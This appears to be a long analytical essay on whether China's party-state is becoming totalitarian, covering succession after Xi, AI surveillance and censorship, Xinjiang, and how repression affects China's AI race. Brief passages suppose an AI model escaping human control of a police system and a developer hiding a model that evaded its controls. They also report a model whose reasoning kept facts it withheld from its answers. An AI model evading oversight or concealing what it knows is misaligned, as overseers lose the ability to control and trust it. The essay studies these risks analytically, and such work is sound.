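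Chenggang Xu, a Chinese-born economist at Stanford, thinks China never stopped being totalitarian. *The Totalitarian Gene* (Pei 2026), a favourable review of Xu's book, explains his idea of "regionally administered totalitarianism". Beijing appoints the provincial leaders and lets them run the economy, and they compete for its approval. In 1958 they competed by reporting false grain harvests. After 1979 Beijing promoted officials for economic growth, so they attracted investors and protected private firms. Xu's account explains very well how one system could produce both a famine and a boom. But if the word "totalitarian" fits China in both 1970 and 2005, we can't learn much from it about how people lived.

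The political scientist Tang Tsou argued that who holds power and how far the state reaches into society are separate questions, and he called extreme reach "totalism". On this view, a party can keep all political power and still withdraw from daily life, as China's did after Mao, or return to it during a pandemic. The Council on Foreign Relations prefers this approach to the label "neo-totalitarian", which the scholar David Shambaugh applies to China since 2012.

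Other scholars think the main change is that one man now rules an authoritarian system. Susan Shirk, a former American diplomat, argued in *Overreach* (2022) that repression was already growing under Hu, because the security and propaganda chiefs expanded their own domains and nobody stopped them. She thinks officials under Xi compete to prove their loyalty and are afraid to report mistakes. Stein Ringen, a Norwegian political scientist, is harder to classify. In *The Truth About China*, he describes power moving to Beijing, within Beijing to the party, and within the party to the leader. According to Clark (2018), he considered the end of presidential term limits a mistake but not a fatal one.

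Some of the sharpest criticism of one-man rule came from inside China. In *Viral Alarm*, Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accused officials of working harder to censor the internet than to protect people from the new coronavirus. Tsinghua dismissed him in 2020 after police briefly detained him.

A more favourable reading is that the party survives by adapting. In 2003 Andrew Nathan, an American political scientist, attributed China's "authoritarian resilience" to orderly successions, promotion on merit and channels for complaint. Xi has since weakened several of these features, above all orderly succession. Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry argued in *Mao's Invisible Hand* (2011) that the party's habit of trying policies locally before adopting them nationally came from its years as a guerrilla army. Xiao Gongqin, a Shanghai historian, has argued since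 the late 1980s that China needs a strong modernising government before it can have democracy.

The party rejects all these labels. It calls its system "whole-process people's democracy" and says it consults citizens continuously instead of only at elections. Its 2021 resolution on history presents Xi's rule as a cure for the corruption and lax discipline of the years before him, and its constitution forbids personality cults. Corruption was very widespread by 2012. But citizens cannot remove the people who claim to consult them, and Freedom House, among others, thinks a cult of Xi exists.

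By the definition used here, "authoritarian" still fits China better than "totalitarian", except in Xinjiang. The party has moved a long way towards totalitarian rule in its leadership and its treatment of independent groups, and some way in ideology. It has moved much less in its control of the economy and private life, and it mobilised the whole population only during the pandemic. Pei is right that the party has kept the institutions it would need to go further.

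### After Xi

Xi will be 74 when the next party congress meets in autumn 2027, and most analysts expect him to take a fourth five-year term. Some think he may also take the title of party chairman, which Mao held. He might stay beyond that term. The Diplomat's *China’s Political Calendar as a Guide to Leadership Succession* (2025) notes that his target date for achieving "socialist modernisation" is 2035, when he will be 82, the age at which Mao died.

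A party meeting in October 2026 brought no sign of a successor, according to El Espectador's *Las sillas vacías en China*. An heir would become a rival centre of power, but one chosen too late might be too weak to keep the job. Deccan Herald's *China Leadership* reports that Xi considers the choice of Mikhail Gorbachev the Soviet Union's fatal mistake, so he will probably value loyalty above all. The youngest members of the current Politburo were born in 1964 and would be 82 in 2046. A leader aged 65 then would be 45 now, so outsiders have almost no idea who will govern China in 2046.

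The party's record of successions is mixed. Hua Guofeng, whom Mao chose, lost real power to Deng Xiaoping within about two years. Deng then removed two of his own heirs. The handovers of 2002 and 2012 went more smoothly, but Xi has since abandoned the customs behind them. Purges of the army have added another risk. In 1976 a respected old marshal, Ye Jianying, helped Hua arrest Mao's radical allies before they could take over. Few generals of that standing remain, which makes a coup less likely but also leaves few people who could settle a dispute.

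A new leader might well loosen control. Stalin's successors and Mao's both ended mass terror within a few years, partly because senior officials wanted to feel safe themselves. In North Korea, however, little changed when Kim Il Sung passed power to his son. A move to democracy is much less likely than a loosening of control. Xu argues that totalitarian regimes end only by revolution, and that Taiwan could reform because its government had been authoritarian rather than totalitarian. Mongolia does not fit this argument easily, because its communist leaders resigned after peaceful protests in 1990 and their party then won a free election. But Mongolia had depended on the Soviet Union, which was also liberalising.

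Pei expects China to change course sharply after Xi, and thinks the worse off Xi leaves the country, the more likely it is to open up. He points out that the disaster of the Cultural Revolution made Deng's reforms possible. By the same reasoning, if transformative AI had made China rich and dominant by the time Xi left, his successor would have much less reason to change the system.

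## How AI could deepen or weaken the party's control

AI could also give Xi's successors better ways to resist change. Chinese police have bought facial recognition for more than a decade, and it seems to help them prevent protests. But the measured effects are moderate and come from AI far weaker than transformative AI.

### What facial recognition did to protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police purchases of facial recognition, found by searching nearly 3 million government contracts, with 9,267 reported episodes of unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. They also bought more cameras. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits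 worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what equipment the police have. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less where police already had a lot of AI. One more standard deviation of police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half when police had also added cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

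The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the data fit anything from almost no effect to about a half. The unrest figures come from news reports, which censors can suppress, although the pattern was similar for more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

Police money also improved the technology. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these products were for commercial customers.

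### Surveillance, arrests and welfare

Better information about its opponents may lead a government to arrest more people and spend less on public services for everyone else. Xu Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from the merely discontented, and so has to pay for public services that keep the discontented quiet. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

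Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police project that linked population records, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who went to stop the trip. The project reached different counties at different times, so Xu could compare counties that had it with those that did not yet. Counties with a completed first-stage system spent 4–12% more on public security. Counties in the later camera pilot each had nearly 0.1 more political prisoners a year, when the average was 0.13. Welfare spending grew more slowly where the first-stage system was in place, and in one of Xu's models the shortfall was about as large as the increase in security spending.

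By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Police may already have jailed most active opponents, or the others may have learned to hide.

People may also resent digital surveillance less than informers. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) found, in an experiment with over 500 Chinese students, that both digital and in-person surveillance discouraged civic participation, but that digital surveillance did less harm to people's trust in each other and in the government.

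### Language models as censors

In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), an exiled Hong Kong politician, tells of a user who joked about the conversation in a private WeChat message to a colleague. The message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. According to Law, AI scans everything first and people decide the doubtful cases. AI does much of the routine work and deletes posts within seconds, according to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*.

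People are still necessary partly because repression spoils the data that AI learns from. People who fear punishment say less or use code words, so censorship models have fewer examples of real dissent to learn from. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Using an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data, Yang found that these models became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when the party needs them most. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem.

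Text from freer countries can help censors, which is why Yang (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, thinks autocracies gain from the open internet. Law is more sceptical, because Chinese slang and puns differ from what people write on Western sites. He advises Chinese people abroad to write plainly, so that censors have less coded language to learn from.

Large language models may reduce the problem, since they learn from a much wider range of text than a model trained only on censored posts. Recent tests suggest that Chinese models retain information that they omit from their answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 in Mandarin on 646 sensitive topics and found that its reasoning often included sensitive facts that its answers left out.

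Developers' rules on what to refuse are often cruder than the distinctions their models can make. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models refuse to help organise people much more often than they refuse to express a political position, even when the activity is lawful, peaceful and pro-government. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found the same priority among human censors, who tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that might bring crowds together. Yet when asked only to classify requests, three of the models correctly labelled political criticism as not organising 95% of the time. A censor built on such a model could be far more precise than today's filters.

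Strictness also varies between companies. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless political claims but only 18% of requests about claims critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical claims, and its developer's separate filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests about them. Ten of the 19 models tested had a drop of less than 10 points.

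Police are also beginning to use language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of AI in policing, courts and prisons. There is much less evidence on how well AI works in these settings than on how well it censors.

### The people behind the cameras

Minxin Pei, who thinks China has become totalitarian again, concludes that its surveillance depends more on labour and organisation than on technology. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates from local yearbooks that 0.7–1.1% of the population, or 10 to 15 million people, are informants, most of them unpaid. Party committees for law and order divide surveillance work among the police, universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies.

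This lets China keep its secret police small. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) cites Pei's estimate that the main domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. To match the ratio of East Germany's Stasi, which had 91,000 full-time officers in a country of 16 million, China would need more than 8 million.

Police blacklists cover 7 to 13 million people. On sensitive dates, local officials may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching everyone on the lists that closely would take between 37 and 64 million people, so the authorities have to choose whom to watch most closely. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population turned against the government.

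He also doubts that outsiders know much about how the technology performs, because most studies count purchases. Cameras need constant cleaning, and people can wear masks or leave their phones at home. But his evidence comes from years when machines could collect far more data than they could analyze, and AI is changing that.

### Xinjiang

The party's control has gone furthest in Xinjiang, where the authorities used surveillance to help decide whom to intern. From 2016 the police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined checkpoint records, phone searches, camera footage and reports from officials. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it treated 36 types of people as suspicious. Warning signs included using too much electricity, avoiding neighbours and often leaving home by the back door.

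In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked police bulletin. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706. The government called the camps vocational training centres and the campaign a response to terrorism, after attacks that had killed dozens of people. But it detained people for praying, travelling abroad or having relatives there, and the United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that its actions might be crimes against humanity.

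The system in Xinjiang used enormous numbers of people. The regional government advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a year, and more than a million officials visited local families, often sleeping in their homes. At the same ratio to population, the whole of China would need 5.6 million new security staff and about 60 million visiting officials, which is more than half the party's membership. Xinjiang shows how far the party will go against a minority it fears, but the party could hardly spare enough people to extend such control to everyone, so it would need AI to do most of the work.

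### Watching everyone at low cost

Phones, cameras and payment apps already record much of what people in China do. If the limit on surveillance is a shortage of staff to examine those records, and AI can do that work, the party could watch everyone instead of just one person in a hundred.

China already has enough computing power for AI to read all the text its internet users send and receive. Suppose each of its 1.05 billion users sends and receives 10,000 tokens a day. A small model with 10 billion parameters could read all of it on about 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming two calculations per parameter for each token and chips running at 30% of their peak. Huawei's chip output for 2026 is equivalent to over 100 times that many H100s. American export controls will therefore not prevent mass surveillance of messages, though video would take far more computing.

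Predicting who will organise a protest is harder than reading people's messages. If one adult in 10,000 would organise a protest, and a system classified 99% of people correctly, it would flag about 109,000 real organisers and 11 million other people. Officers would waste nearly all their time on the wrong people, unless the party was willing to punish everyone the system flagged. In Xinjiang the party punished very large numbers of people on weak evidence, but doing so everywhere could turn loyal citizens into enemies. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can frighten people into silence, but can also help them coordinate if they have public information.

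### Replacing people who might refuse

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. A crackdown needs thousands of soldiers, police and officials, and can fail if enough of them refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. Robots and AI agents that obeyed every order would remove this check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that such machines could even let a few people seize a state without wider support.

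Soldiers' refusal to obey orders was already a weak check on the party. When a general refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, the party used other units to clear Tiananmen Square and court-martialled him. Local officials probably restrain Beijing more often than soldiers do, by ignoring orders or carrying them out slowly. AI agents could take over much of these officials' work long before robots could replace an army.

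However, whoever controls the software of an automated force controls the force. Instead of thousands of soldiers, a ruler would have to worry about a few engineers and commanders, any of whom might be able to turn the whole force against him. Xi has purged generals he appointed himself, so he would have good reason to fear this. He could require several people to approve each major order, but then those people could refuse.

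### A state that does not need its workers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn that AI could give governments less reason to care what citizens want. Governments educate people and keep them healthy partly because they need their work and taxes. That need would shrink if AI did the work and its owners paid most of the taxes. The title comes from the "resource curse", the theory that oil money lets rulers ignore their people.

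von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, applies similar reasoning to democracies. European rulers often extended the vote around major wars, when they needed soldiers and higher taxes, and industrial economies made educated workers more valuable. Large-scale automation could weaken all these reasons for sharing power.

The resource curse is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, using data going back to 1800 for some countries, that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Norway remained a democracy, and the Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens. China's government depends less directly on workers than most governments do, since personal income tax provides less than a tenth of its tax revenue.

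Needing people less would not give a government a reason to control every part of their lives. Stalin and Mao controlled workers closely partly because they needed labour for steel mills and grain harvests. A government that relied on machines instead might neglect its citizens and only stop them from rebelling. Such rule could be terrible, but it would lack the mass mobilisation that helps to define totalitarianism.

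### Mass unemployment

If AI took most jobs within a few years, hundreds of millions of people could lose their incomes and have time to protest. The party might respond with more police or more welfare. Xu found that welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with better surveillance, which suggests that technology could make the party more likely to choose repression. Xi has also warned against "welfarism" that supports lazy people.

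China has faced large layoffs before. State companies laid off more than 25 million workers between 1998 and 2003. When tens of thousands protested in the north-eastern cities of Liaoyang and Daqing in 2002, the authorities jailed several leaders and paid workers some of what they were owed. The government also expanded a minimum income scheme for poor city residents. The party survived by combining repression and welfare, without returning to Mao's methods, although a fast-growing private sector was also creating new jobs.

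Transformative AI would make welfare much easier to afford. If the economy were several times larger, China could give everyone today's average income and still have most of its output left. Unemployment is therefore most dangerous to the party if jobs disappear before the new wealth arrives. The party seems to want to slow job losses, since Chinese authorities have publicised court rulings that stop companies from dismissing workers simply because AI can replace them.

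### War and emergency powers

War gives governments a reason to censor news, direct labour and treat opponents as traitors. In October 1950, as Chinese troops entered the Korean War, Mao stepped up a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" in which, by the party's own count, the authorities executed at least 700,000 people. A contest over transformative AI could create a similar emergency without fighting, especially if both governments expected sabotage.

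But war also makes rulers depend on their people, and failure can bring down a government. The Greek junta fell in 1974 after its coup in Cyprus led to a Turkish invasion, and Argentina's generals gave up power after losing the Falklands War in 1982. Emergency measures often end with the emergency. A long period of tension would probably strengthen the party's control more than a war would, because it would justify that control without the risk of defeat.

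### Fear of uncontrolled AI

A party that tolerates no rival organisation might see an AI it could not control as a political threat. It could put all powerful AI under a few officials, require licences for large computers and monitor anyone able to build a dangerous model. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, thinks that if China led in AI, the state would probably already have centralised the country's AI developers. According to one reader of the essay, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he had met a Politburo member in China and found him very serious about the risk of AI takeover.

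The government could centralise AI without controlling everybody. It could supervise a few hundred large data centres, much as it controls nuclear material, and leave households alone. Citizens would be in greater danger if powerful models could run on ordinary computers, because the government would then have to watch far more people to prevent misuse. The same is true if the party kept the best AI for itself and used it on them.

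### What could weaken the party's hold

AI cannot give leaders a true picture of the country if it learns from false reports. Officials who once invented grain harvests could also invent data, and a model trained on their figures would make the lies seem more credible. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), by a co-author of an earlier essay on this problem, admits that the essay offered plausible claims and praises Yang for testing a similar idea. The party can check some reports against satellite images, electricity use and payments, but it is much harder to check whether people secretly want a different government.

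Officials also resist surveillance of themselves, and local leaders have little reason to buy a system that could send them to prison. In 2019 the South China Morning Post described an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which compared officials' bank records and property with government databases. It had helped catch 8,721 officials, but only about 30 counties and cities had tried it, and some had switched it off.

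Junior staff are easier to monitor than senior officials. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on "grid workers", who monitor households and settle disputes in small areas. Many now carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang's team found that protests declined in cities that monitored grid workers this way. Resistance within the state may therefore protect senior officials more than ordinary people.

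Citizens will have AI too, and they can retrain open-weight models to remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Such a model could help people to understand the law, invent new code words or expose false statistics. But it cannot supply the people needed for a mass protest, and Beijing could require phones to run only approved models.

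The party may not be able to trust its own models. DeepSeek's model had learned facts that its developer did not want it to state, and distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, could bring in other unwanted ideas from American models. Nobody can yet inspect an advanced model and be sure how it would behave in a crisis. A government that used AI to run its police would have to give it wide access. If that AI escaped human control, it would already have the means to rule.

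### Whether such rule could last

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that totalitarian rule could become stable if technology solved two problems. One is succession, since both Stalin's and Mao's systems softened after their deaths. The other is the existence of freer and richer countries, which tempt leaders to reform and citizens to leave. Extending leaders' lives could postpone succession, better surveillance could expose disloyal officials, and a world government would leave no other countries for comparison.

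Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remained. These are guesses, but they show how much his worry depends on world government. A dominant China that left other states independent would not create the single-country world he considered most dangerous.

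AI strengthens Caplan's case in one respect. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution could store its goals exactly and have AI systems enforce them for a very long time, correcting each other's errors. Systems that reliably followed these goals would not die or abandon the ideology, as human officials can, so a state could survive many changes of leader.

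To rely on AI for control, the party would have to make advanced systems follow instructions reliably. Its leaders would also have to agree on what those instructions were and who could change them, and they already struggle to agree on a successor to Xi. Even if Xi lived to 150, he would lose power if someone else gained control of the AI systems.

Permanent rule might also become milder. OscarD suggests that a party nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from protest, and might allow more speech while using drones to stop any attempt at violence. He accepts that even firmly established authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed. Deng's reforms are a partial exception, but in the 1980s the party needed farmers and entrepreneurs to make the country richer, and a party with transformative AI might not need them.

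### The same machinery in other countries

Most of these pressures would affect any state. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* points out that democratic governments also use digital tools for repression, and von Knebel thinks automation threatens democracy. An American president with robot soldiers would depend less on officers loyal to the constitution.

China differs from the United States mainly in where it starts. An American government that wanted total control would have to overcome independent courts, a free press, state governments and elections. The party has already removed or subdued most such obstacles, so the need for human labour and the reluctance of officials, both of which AI could weaken, account for a larger share of the remaining limits on its power.

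### How likely it is

A useful estimate has to distinguish between tighter control, totalitarian rule and rule that nobody can end, and it should start from history. Most totalitarian governments became totalitarian soon after taking power. Long-established authoritarian parties have rarely become so, though Romania moved in that direction after 1971, when Nicolae Ceaușescu built up his personality cult. Based on history alone, the chance of China's party becoming totalitarian over twenty years might be 5–10%.

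The figure for China should be higher, because the party kept its old institutions and has tightened control since 2012. Transformative AI would raise it further by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. The counter-pressures lower it somewhat, as does the possibility that a government with such tools would see no need to mobilise people. The estimates below assume that transformative AI arrives by about 2046 and that the party is still in power. They are rough judgements, and someone who expects AI to replace officials quickly could defend higher ones.

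| Outcome in the mid-2040s | Rough chance |
|---|---|
| Clearly tighter control of daily life than in 2026 | 60–75% |
| Totalitarian rule | 15–30% |
| Totalitarian rule that neither a succession nor a revolt could realistically end | 1–5% |

The strongest sign of a move towards totalitarian rule would be the use of Xinjiang's methods, such as detaining people because a computer flagged them, in provinces without a large minority population. Three other signs would be almost as strong: compulsory political activity for ordinary citizens, with AI checking who took part; police robots under direct central command; and a ban on running unapproved models at home. If protests declined even though cities used far fewer informants and neighbourhood grid workers, that would suggest AI was replacing the labour the system has depended on.

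The estimates would fall if power changed hands in an orderly way after Xi, if people gained legal rights to welfare that local officials could not withdraw from critics, or if some independent charities and newspapers returned. More cameras alone should hardly change the estimates, because cameras without AI made no measurable difference to protests.

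## Whether tighter political control helps or hinders China's rise

If the party moved towards totalitarian rule in the next few years, China would probably be less likely to become the dominant power, because it still depends on human researchers, private founders and foreign customers. The same move would hurt its chances much less once AI could do most research and factory work. Authoritarian governments seem to be good at building heavy industry, but China's government is already authoritarian, so it is unclear what even tighter control would add.

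### Two centuries of industrialisation

In *Regimes and Industrialization*, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) tested whether autocracies industrialise more than democracies, using data that go back to 1816 for some countries. They examined how each country's industry changed as its government became more or less democratic, controlling for income, population and worldwide trends. Because a power station can affect an economy for decades, they counted each country's whole democratic history, giving recent years slightly more weight.

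The table illustrates the results with two similar countries that start with a history of harsh autocratic rule. One becomes about as democratic as Taiwan is today and stays that way for ten years, while the other remains an autocracy. The table shows how far ahead the autocracy would be five years later.

| Measure | Countries and years | Estimated lead of the autocracy | How well the result holds up |
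|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 92, 1852–1993 | 49% | Weak once the model allows for earlier freight |
| Energy use | 175, 1816–2012 | Larger than for rail freight | Best of the four |
| Iron and steel output | 181, 1816–2012 | 24% | Uncertain year by year, clearer in five- and ten-year averages |
| Manufacturing's share of GDP | 153, 1960–2017 | About 3 percentage points | Holds in most tests |

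The paper suggests three reasons. Autocrats depend on a small elite, which they can reward with cheap loans and protected markets. They have more to fear from lost wars and revolts, so they want steel and railways. They can also clear land and break strikes by force. Leaving out countries with a socialist legal tradition barely changes the results, so the results do not just reflect the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao.

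Heavy industry is different from wealth, and Gerring and colleagues do not claim that autocracies grow richer faster. Other research suggests that democracies do. Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% over 25 years.

The study also compares autocracies with democracies rather than harsh autocracies with milder ones. Its preliminary comparison of military, one-man and other kinds of regime showed no clear pattern. The evidence therefore supports the claim that China can build faster than the United States, but gives no reason to think more repression would make it faster still.

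### Concentrating chips and money

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to make full use of China's "new nationwide system" for AI, meaning the state's power to concentrate resources on a strategic technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California San Diego, discussed how Beijing might send every Huawei chip to one company in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025). Two vice premiers have relevant roles: Ding Xuexiang oversees cybersecurity and AI, and He Lifeng oversees investment. Xi could make them share the job or give it all to Ding by decree.

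A national AI project in China could have about ten times DeepSeek's compute, according to the AI Futures Project's figures. By Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, that increase is worth more than the current gap between American and Chinese models. But Xi could order such a project today without tightening control of society. He has not done so, perhaps because it would take chips away from the factories and hospitals that are supposed to adopt AI.

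Concentrating money can also make mistakes bigger. In 2017 a start-up in Wuhan called HSMC promised to make advanced chips, with local government backing and a planned investment of about $20 billion. Its founders had no experience in chipmaking, and the project collapsed in 2020.

### Automation without elections

A government that does not face elections can automate jobs that voters would want to protect. American east-coast dockworkers won a contract in 2025 that bans fully automated machinery, and Donald Trump, newly elected, supported them. Shanghai opened a largely automated container terminal in 2017.

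Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, organised a meeting in early 2024 at which American and Chinese specialists ranked about eight risks from AI. The Chinese specialists ranked unemployment second to last, he told the Center for Humane Technology in 2025. He thinks they were confident because China had laid off millions of state workers in the 1990s and still prospered. Since then he has heard more concern about jobs. The party has some advantage in pushing automation because it cannot be voted out, but its fear of protests limits that advantage. More repression might increase it, since the party could then automate further before it had to compensate people.

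### What the technology crackdown cost

In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale, beginning a campaign that spread quickly. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). That July they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, days after it listed its shares in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, though the campaign was not the only cause.

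Venture capital investment in China has fallen every year since 2021, even in AI, according to Sheehan. He blames the crackdown, the pandemic and poor returns on early investments, and nobody has reliably separated their effects. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out much of China's state funding, but they suggest that Chinese start-ups are short of money as well as chips.

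The damage to Chinese models is harder to see. They stayed about seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and 2025. DeepSeek could rely on money from its parent, a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent on profits from their other businesses. Officials also wanted investors to move from consumer apps to chips and machinery, and some did. Still, Xi invited Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's founder to a public meeting in February 2025, which suggests he thought the campaign had frightened entrepreneurs too much.

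### Keeping researchers and companies at home

The party has since tightened its control over AI researchers. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decide whom to restrict by importance to the country as well as by rank. In September, new rules let the authorities impose exit bans on anyone they consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Bloomberg then reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips (cited in 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026)).

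Travel restrictions keep AI experts in China but may deter others from returning. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done very well at bringing talent home, but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys". Ambitious students may also leave before they become important enough for the authorities to stop them. The evidence so far is only anecdotal, and some of it conflicts with these concerns. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* names two chip researchers who recently returned.

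The sale of Manus, which makes AI agents, shows how the party treats companies that try to leave. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* describes what happened:

- **May to July 2025:** Manus raises $75 million in a round led by an American investor, closes its Chinese offices and moves to Singapore without asking Beijing.
- **December 2025:** Meta buys it for more than $2 billion.
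- **March 2026:** Regulators summon the two founders to Beijing, then bar them from leaving China.
- **April 2026:** Beijing orders the companies to undo the sale.

China's order blocking Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company, was mainly a warning against similar deals, according to a person briefed on it who is cited in The Irish Times' *China blocks Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (2026). The order also had a direct effect, as Manus became independent again in September and began hiring a team to build products for China (Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*). But if founders cannot sell to foreign buyers, investors will pay less for Chinese start-ups, and future founders may start their companies abroad.

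### Controls on exporting models

In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which could restrict the transfer abroad of China's strongest models. The controls would cover models trained on important Chinese data that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). Companies could still sell access over the internet, and open-source models would get easier treatment, such as automatic licences. Exporters have to register while officials consider the rules, which earlier revisions of the export control list did not require (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026), so Beijing seems to want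 to oversee AI exports more than to stop them.

Such controls would be more useful to China if it were ahead. Tom Davidson thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only by stopping its technology from spreading, and these controls would give Beijing a way to do that. While China is behind, it has less to protect, and its open models attract foreign users and developers who improve them.

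Releasing open models also eases foreign distrust of Chinese AI. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and in early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app and Australia banned it from government devices. A foreign company that downloads an open model can run it without sending any data to China, though the model could still contain hidden flaws. If Beijing restricted downloads and became more repressive, wealthy countries would probably buy less Chinese AI, but poorer countries might have little choice. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that China's offer could attract countries that cannot afford the best American models.

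### Who tells Xi bad news

Xi makes many decisions himself. Shih estimates that Chinese leaders spend about 270 days a year in policy meetings. Xi has moved many decisions from the party's top committee, where members had equal formal rank, to small groups that he chairs. Nearly all the other members of these groups rank below him, and nobody dares to argue.

Lower-level officials have reason to hide problems. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An AI company might hide a failed training run, or a model that had evaded its controls. More repression would make this worse. But Shih thinks experts have many ways to reach the leadership. Shih also thinks the worst decisions come when a good policy would reduce the party's power, and better information would not prevent those decisions.

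### The Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union built heavy industry quickly but failed in computing. Its steel output more than quadrupled between 1928 and 1940, and by the early 1970s it made more steel than the United States. Planners could raise output by setting targets in tonnes, moving peasants into factories and copying foreign plants. The early industrial drive also brought terrible human suffering, including the famine of 1932–33.

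Soviet computing started well. A team in Kyiv had one of continental Europe's first computers working by 1951. But ministries built incompatible machines and kept them secret from each other. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they had little reason to stop production to install a computer. There was hardly any consumer market to pay for better chips, and Western export controls limited what the country could buy. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, but the first copies didn't appear until the early 1970s, when the design was already years old.

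Soviet officials also blocked a plan that might have helped. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the economy, but ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the Politburo refused to fund the full version. Benjamin Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that rivalry between ministries did more damage than any shortage of technical skill.

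China today has the competing companies, consumers and export markets that the Soviet Union lacked, and totalitarian rule would threaten all three. But Soviet growth also slowed because the country ran out of peasants to move into factories. If robots could build more robots, a planner would not run out of workers, and the Soviet method of building more of the same might work for much longer.

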